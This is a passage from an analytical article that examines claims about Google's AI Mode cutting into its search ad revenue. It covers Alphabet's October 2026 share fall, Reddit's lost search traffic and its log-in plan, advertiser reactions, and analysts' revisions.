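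Google wouldn't have to lose many users for a retreat to be a mistake. In the earlier invented example, an ordinary search earns $1 and a search in AI Mode earns 40 cents. Suppose Google closes AI Mode, which had been handling 100 searches worth $40, and half of those searches come back as ordinary ones worth $50, for an apparent gain of $10. But some people leave for a chatbot and start using it for their ordinary searches too. Google would lose the $10 gain if ten average searches left this way, or just two searches that carry ads, which earn $5 each on average.

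This supports Kennedy's claim about retreat but weakens his claim about harm. If people would otherwise have asked Claude or ChatGPT, Google's choice is between 40 cents and nothing, and AI Mode preserves some revenue. AI may still be bad for Google's business overall, but in that case the cause is competition from chatbots, and Google's own AI answers are a partial defence. Kennedy can hold both views only if some AI Mode users would have stayed with ordinary search and others would have left. That is probably true, but whether AI Mode costs Google money would then depend on the size of each group, and he has no figures for either.

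He also treats the decision as all or nothing. Google could keep AI answers for the many searches that carry no ads and steer people who want to buy something towards ordinary results, where it earns more. But people may also want an AI's help with shopping, and would then get it from a competitor.

Google showed little sign of retreating from AI search in the days after the shares fell. On 30 October, a user, Len Raleigh, posted a screenshot of Google's search bar without its AI Mode button. Search Engine Roundtable reported this as a possible test but couldn't reproduce it, and NewsBytes then repeated it as fact, according to Rijo. Raleigh himself had called it "just a test" and still had AI Mode on his other machines. Google had been testing different ways to open AI Mode for more than a year, and that week it was expanding ads in AI Mode to ten more countries.

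### Reddit

Kennedy mentions Reddit's plan to require users to log in and, citing PetaPixel, explains it as a way to stop AI companies' bots from copying the site's discussions. He omits the part of Reddit's announcement that would have best supported his argument.

Reddit told its shareholders on 29 October that visits from search had fallen "meaningfully" in the third quarter and were still falling in October. It warned that if this continued, its daily users could drop in the fourth quarter by a "low-double-digit percentage" from 130 million (Rijo, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m*, 2026). Reuters' *Reddit Puts Logged in Experience First As Google AI Hits Traffic* (2026) reported that search referrals were falling by more than a million a week on average. If each lost referral meant one fewer daily user, Reddit would lose about 13 million daily users in 13 weeks, or 10%, roughly the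 drop it had warned of. Its shares fell 15% that evening according to Newton, and 18% in extended trading according to Reuters.

Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, blamed Google's AI features. The headline of Southern (2026) is *Reddit CEO Says Google's AI Mode 'Does Not Drive Traffic'*. In July he had also complained that "people don't want a summary of reddit, they want reddit", as quoted in Bell (2026), *Reddit's CEO Sure Seems Frustrated With Google's AI Overviews*. But the fall in referrals suggests that the summary was enough for many people, since those who wanted Reddit itself should have clicked through to it.

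Huffman's explanation is plausible, but he has a financial interest in it. Google reportedly pays Reddit $60 million a year for its data, and Reddit can ask for more if Google's answers are taking its visitors. Newton also points out that Reddit's search traffic had surged after Google began to feature forum discussions in its results. Google could have reversed some of that gain by changing its rankings. Whatever the cause, the decline is awkward for Reid, who had named forums among the sites gaining from the way people now search.

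Fischer (2026), in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*, interviewed Huffman, who wanted the log-in plan to keep out scrapers, improve the site for users and help its advertising business. Jen Wong, the chief operating officer, said that logged-in users are about five times as engaged as others, so they see more ads. Reddit also learns more about their interests. Huffman had personally resisted the change because he believed in the open internet.

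Reddit will begin testing the new system outside the United States. People who arrive from a search engine or a shared link will still be able to read the page they came for. This exception limits how well the plan can protect Reddit's discussions from bots, though the plan might persuade more visitors to open an account.

Reddit's results also show that a site can lose search visits without losing money. Its advertising revenue grew 54% to $847 million in the quarter, compared with 64% growth in the previous quarter. More than 80% of what Reddit earns from its audience comes from its app and logged-in users, so losing half of its other visitors would cost it less than a tenth of that income, if the half it lost were worth as much as the half it kept. A local newspaper that depends on people arriving from Google has much less protection. Reddit's results therefore support Kennedy's point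 about lost traffic, but the damage to a site depends on how much of its income comes from people who arrive through search.

Newton thought the two companies' bad days undermined Google's claim that AI answers send better clicks to websites, but he expected Google to come out ahead. Newsroom America's *Google and Reddit Both Stumble as AI Search Eats the Web's Traffic* (2026) summarises his reasoning. Google's answers keep more of the value on its own pages, so websites put their content behind log-ins and sell access to it. AI companies then have to pay for more of their material, which Google can afford better than most of its challengers. If Newton is right, the forces that Kennedy expects to hurt Google could protect it from competitors.

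Newton also made a mistake in writing that advertisers get less from AI Mode than from traditional search, but Schindler had said that Google earns less. Advertisers who pay by the click also pay less when fewer people click, so their return on each dollar may not have changed.

### The AI bubble

Kennedy describes everyone as waiting for an AI bubble to burst, but he offers no evidence that it will. The events of 29 October don't provide much either. Four in five stocks in the S&P 500 rose that day, and Alphabet had just reported that its cloud revenue had doubled, largely because companies wanted AI computing. That demand could still be weaker than it looks. Rijo found in the quarterly filing that the $567.7 billion of future revenue in Alphabet's signed contracts includes $16.8 billion from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google holds a minority stake. Crux AI accounts for only 3% of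 the total, but AI companies that rely on investors' money could also struggle to pay if those investors lost confidence.

The end of a bubble would not necessarily let Google go back to its old form of search. Share prices can collapse while people keep using the technology, as they kept using the internet after the crash of 2000.

John Battelle, who wrote an early book about Google, takes the possibility of a crash seriously but thinks the market overreacted to Alphabet's results. In *Google Crashes, But It Won't Burn*, Battelle (2026) agrees with Kennedy that Google's main business looks vulnerable as people move from traditional search to AI answers. But he argues that investors now treat Google as a stand-in for AI in general, so its shares can fall for reasons unrelated to its own performance. That may explain some of the decline over the previous months, though it fits 29 October less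 well because most of the market rose that day.

Battelle's stronger argument is that Google had had little time to sell ads in AI Mode. It had fully integrated AI Mode into its main search product less than two quarters earlier, and the ads there were newer still. Google has more than two decades of experience selling advertising, and he thinks it could sharply increase the number of ads in its AI answers if it needed to. He doesn't consider whether people would put up with more ads, or whether some would leave for a chatbot with fewer.

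Battelle also predicts that Google will build up its AI advertising over the next two quarters, and that its results for the first quarter of 2027 will set off a rally in the shares. Publishers have no comparable way to win back their lost clicks, so if he is right, Kennedy's comparison will look much weaker. Battelle allows for one exception, a market crash like those of 2000 and 2007, in which case he recommends buying the shares while they are cheap.

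## What happened in November and early December 2026

Kennedy's post included nothing from advertisers, whose money Google would lose if he was right. Some advertisers commented in November, but Alphabet will not report new search figures until its next results. International Business Times' *Is It a Good Time to Buy Alphabet Stock?* (2026) gives 3 February 2027 as the expected date.

### Advertisers

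Marshall Evans, who helps small businesses advertise on Google, told the New York Times in a report on 19 November that in a year he had cut one client's spending on search ads from $2,000 a month to $500. He moved the money to places like Reddit and the streaming service Tubi. "AI takes over such a large amount of the search results now," he said, as Landymore quotes him. Valerie Schlosser of the marketing agency VML told the newspaper this was "arguably the biggest change in searcher behavior".

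Evans's client now spends $4,500 less per quarter. Search revenue missed analysts' forecast by $1.6 billion, and about 350,000 businesses would have to make the same cut to account for that shortfall. 350,000 small businesses could conceivably have done so, but one client's spending isn't enough evidence to know whether they did.

Paid clicks rose 8% overall in the third quarter, and advertisers paid 4% more for each one, though Landymore writes that fewer users are clicking on the ads.

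If advertisers were giving up on search ads in large numbers, we would expect the price of a click to fall even for those who stayed, because an advertiser in Google's auction pays only enough to beat the next rival. In the earlier example with hiking boots, shop A pays $1.51 for a click because it has to beat shop B's Ad Rank of 15. If shop B left and the next rival had an Ad Rank of 12, shop A would pay only $1.21 for the same click.

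Still, Evans could be describing a real change that doesn't show up in the average. If AI answers leave room for fewer ads, companies with large budgets may bid more for the remaining places and price out small businesses. Google's revenue would then rise even as clients like his left. The published figures also stop at the end of September, so they don't include any cuts made since.

Reddit, one of the places where Evans now advertises, is too small to have taken much advertising revenue from Google. Its quarterly advertising revenue grew by about $300 million in a year. Even if all of that increase had come from search budgets, it would equal less than 0.5% of Google's search revenue for the quarter.

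### Search falls below half of Alphabet's revenue

The New York Times also noted that search had brought in less than half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time. The share was 49.7% in the third quarter, down 5.6 percentage points from a year earlier, according to Kadoa's *Google Search Is Less Than 50% of Alphabet's Revenue* (2026). In the previous 31 quarters it had ranged from 52.8% to 62.0%.

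Search revenue grew over the year, although Landymore presents the fall in its share of Alphabet's revenue as part of a "grim picture". That share fell only because Google Cloud's revenue doubled. If we leave cloud out of both quarters, search's share rises slightly, from 64.9% to 65.4%, because search grew faster than YouTube, subscriptions and Alphabet's other businesses taken together.

If search had brought in the extra $1.6 billion that analysts expected, it would have made up 50.3% of Alphabet's revenue, and its share would probably not have fallen below half until the following quarter.

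Search brought in $198.1 billion in 2024, about 57% of Alphabet's revenue, according to figures in Le Monde Informatique's *Google victime de sa propre IA*, and about $250 billion in the four quarters to September 2026. Because search revenue grew, its falling share of the total doesn't support Kennedy's argument. That share is also a poor measure of how much Alphabet depends on search for profit, since Google Services still earned more than three times as much operating profit as Google Cloud in the third quarter.

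### Google's ads in AI Mode

Google expanded ads in AI Mode to ten more countries too late to affect the third quarter, but the expansion could make a large difference to whether AI Mode costs Google money.

Suppose again that 60% of AI Mode searches come from countries without ads, and that the rest earn as much as ordinary searches. The average AI Mode search then earns 40% of what an ordinary one does, and Google loses money unless at least 60% of AI Mode searches are new. If the ten countries account for half of the searches that had no ads, the average rises to 70% and only 30% need to be new, so Google could make money even if most AI Mode searches replaced ordinary ones.

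The real gain will probably be smaller at first, because Google has to attract advertisers in each country.

Rijo noted on 4 November that Google's search engine has no setting to turn off AI Overviews or AI Mode, although users can choose a "Web" filter to see plain links. Silverio (2026) wrote in *How Is AI Really Impacting Google?* on 2 December that the company had released very little data about AI's effect on its search business.

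February's results may not settle the matter either, because they will include the Christmas shopping season. Online spending on Black Friday rose 11% to a record $13.1 billion, according to Adobe Analytics figures in Reuters' *Wall Street climbs; Alphabet and other AI stocks rebound* (2026). Shops pay for more clicks when people are buying more, so search revenue could grow faster without any improvement in AI Mode.

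### The share price after 29 October

Alphabet's shares, which had fallen after the results, rose with most technology shares on 4 November, the day after the US midterm elections, Bloomberg reported. Stash Graham, whose investment firm owns Alphabet shares, still told Bloomberg there was cause for concern if search was no longer as profitable for Google as it had been.

Early on 19 November, Alphabet's shares were at about $290, slightly above their close on the day of the record fall. They then lost 6% in 24 hours, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 6.08% to $272.17* (2026), and closed on 20 November at their lowest price in more than a year.

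| Date | Class A share price | Compared with 28 October |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October, before the results | $324.89 | |
| 29 October, close | $283.82 | −13% |
| 19 November, early morning | about $290 | −11% |
| 20 November, close | $265.29 | −18% |
| Lowest point in November | $238.05 | −27% |
| 30 November, estimated | about $293 | −10% |

Alphabet's shares fell 2.7% on 20 November, the day after The New York Times published its report on search ads, but investors were selling AI shares in general. The chip company Broadcom, which helps design Google's TPUs, fell more than 12% the same day. International Business Times attributed Broadcom's fall to unconfirmed reports that Google would cut its chip shipments the following year. Such a cut has no obvious connection with how many people click on search ads.

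The recovery had little to do with search either. On Monday 30 November the shares rose about 7%, and *Google holt im KI-Wettlauf auf* (2026), a German market report, attributed the rise to Google's progress in the competition to build the best AI. Reuters reported a general rebound in AI shares, with Broadcom up more than 5% and the computing company CoreWeave up almost 9%.

The last price in the table is an estimate from two sources. Silverio reports that Alphabet's shares were down almost 6% for the year, and the yearly loss that Jadeja gave after the results suggests that they started 2026 at a little over $310. Together, these figures imply a price of roughly $293. The German article *Alphabet-Aktie +15%* (2026) seems to imply a lower price, because a 15% recovery from $238.05 would reach only $274. But adding Monday's 7% rise to $274 gives $293, so the 15% probably excludes that rise.

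If the estimate is right, Alphabet finished November about 3% above its close on 29 October, in a month when the S&P 500 fell about 3%. The shares had not returned to their pre-results price, as Silverio says, but they had stopped underperforming the market. That fits Battelle's view that investors treat Google as a stand-in for AI. It also means we can learn much less about AI Mode from November's price movements than from the fall on 29 October.

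Some commentators nonetheless treated the damage to search as established. On 25 November, McIntyre (2026) wrote in *Alphabet Is Most Beat Down AI Company* that Alphabet's AI had undermined its search business, and called this "old news". He gave no figures for the damage. He was more concerned that Apple might replace Gemini with its own AI, and that Alphabet was misspending money on data centres.

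McIntyre describes Alphabet as having tens of billions of dollars in positive cash flow each year, but its free cash flow was negative in the last two quarters. In the third quarter, Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine over its Android phone software, according to the quarterly filing that Rijo examined. Without the fine, free cash flow that quarter would have been about minus $3.9 billion instead of minus $9.1 billion.

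### What analysts changed

Citi cut its price target from $447 to $375 but kept its buy rating, according to 金融界's *大行评级｜花旗：降Alphabet目标价至375美元，整体不确定性上升* (2026), a Chinese report of 2 November. The bank blamed the disappointing results mainly on slower search growth, which it thought had outweighed the good news from cloud. It expected investors to focus on how much Google could earn from AI Overviews and AI Mode, on chip sales, and on the cost of data centres.

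CNBC's Investing Club, which recommends shares to its members, lowered its price target for Alphabet from $400 to $350. EconoTimes' *CNBC Investing Club Cuts Alphabet Rating While Holding Its Position* (2026) reports that the club also downgraded the shares but kept the ones it held because it found cloud's growth encouraging. On 6 November, Bernstein kept a neutral rating and a target of $325, according to dpa-AFX's *BERNSTEIN RESEARCH stuft Alphabet A-Aktie auf 'Neutral'* (2026). That target is almost exactly the share price before the results.

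Analysts' average price target for Alphabet was about $422 when Jadeja wrote about the fall and about $396 three weeks later. That is a drop of around 6%, compared with the 18% that the shares had lost by then, so analysts seem to have thought that Alphabet's long-term profits had changed less than its share price. However, the two averages may come from different lists of analysts, and such averages can include old targets that nobody has updated.

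Jadeja argues for buying partly because Alphabet traded at only 13 times its earnings, compared with 29 for Microsoft and 22 for Meta. That ratio makes the shares look cheaper than they were, because the past year's earnings include the second quarter's $99 billion paper gain on Alphabet's shareholdings. Without that gain, the ratio would have been roughly 20.

Later in the month, UBS lowered its forecast for cloud growth, according to 财联社's *海外研选* (2026). UBS expected Alphabet to sell about $77 billion of TPUs in 2027, close to Bank of America's estimate, but thought that selling hardware and renting out expensive computing power could reduce cloud's profit margins. If UBS is right, Alphabet will need the profits from search for longer, and poor earnings from AI Mode will matter more.

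### A bigger market and a smaller share

Silverio's article for Prof G Media, a publisher of business newsletters and podcasts, comes closest to testing Kennedy's claim. She concludes that AI has expanded the search market but reduced Google's share of it, and that each search is now harder to make money from and less likely to send readers to other websites. Her detailed figures for Google's share are behind a paywall.

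It is quite possible for Google to grow while its market share shrinks. She notes that half of American adults now use AI chatbots, a quarter of them daily, and that most traditional measures of Google's market share leave chatbots out. OpenAI said in early November that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google’s*).

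Suppose Google handled 100 searches last year and ChatGPT handled 5. If Google now handles 115 and ChatGPT handles 23, a fifth as many as Google, then Google's share of the total has fallen from 95% (100 of 105) to 83% (115 of 138), even though its searches rose 15%. Pichai could therefore be right that searches were growing unusually fast, even if Google was losing share to chatbots.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in a high number, and Ehsan points out that its comparison lacks a baseline. The result also depends on what counts as a search. Someone who asks ChatGPT to rewrite an email, for example, wouldn't have used Google for that.

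Silverio's conclusion that each search is harder to make money from matches Kennedy's argument more directly, though Google has admitted this only about AI Mode.

Her finding about market share suggests competition from chatbots at least as much as it supports Kennedy's explanation that Google's own summaries take clicks from its ads.
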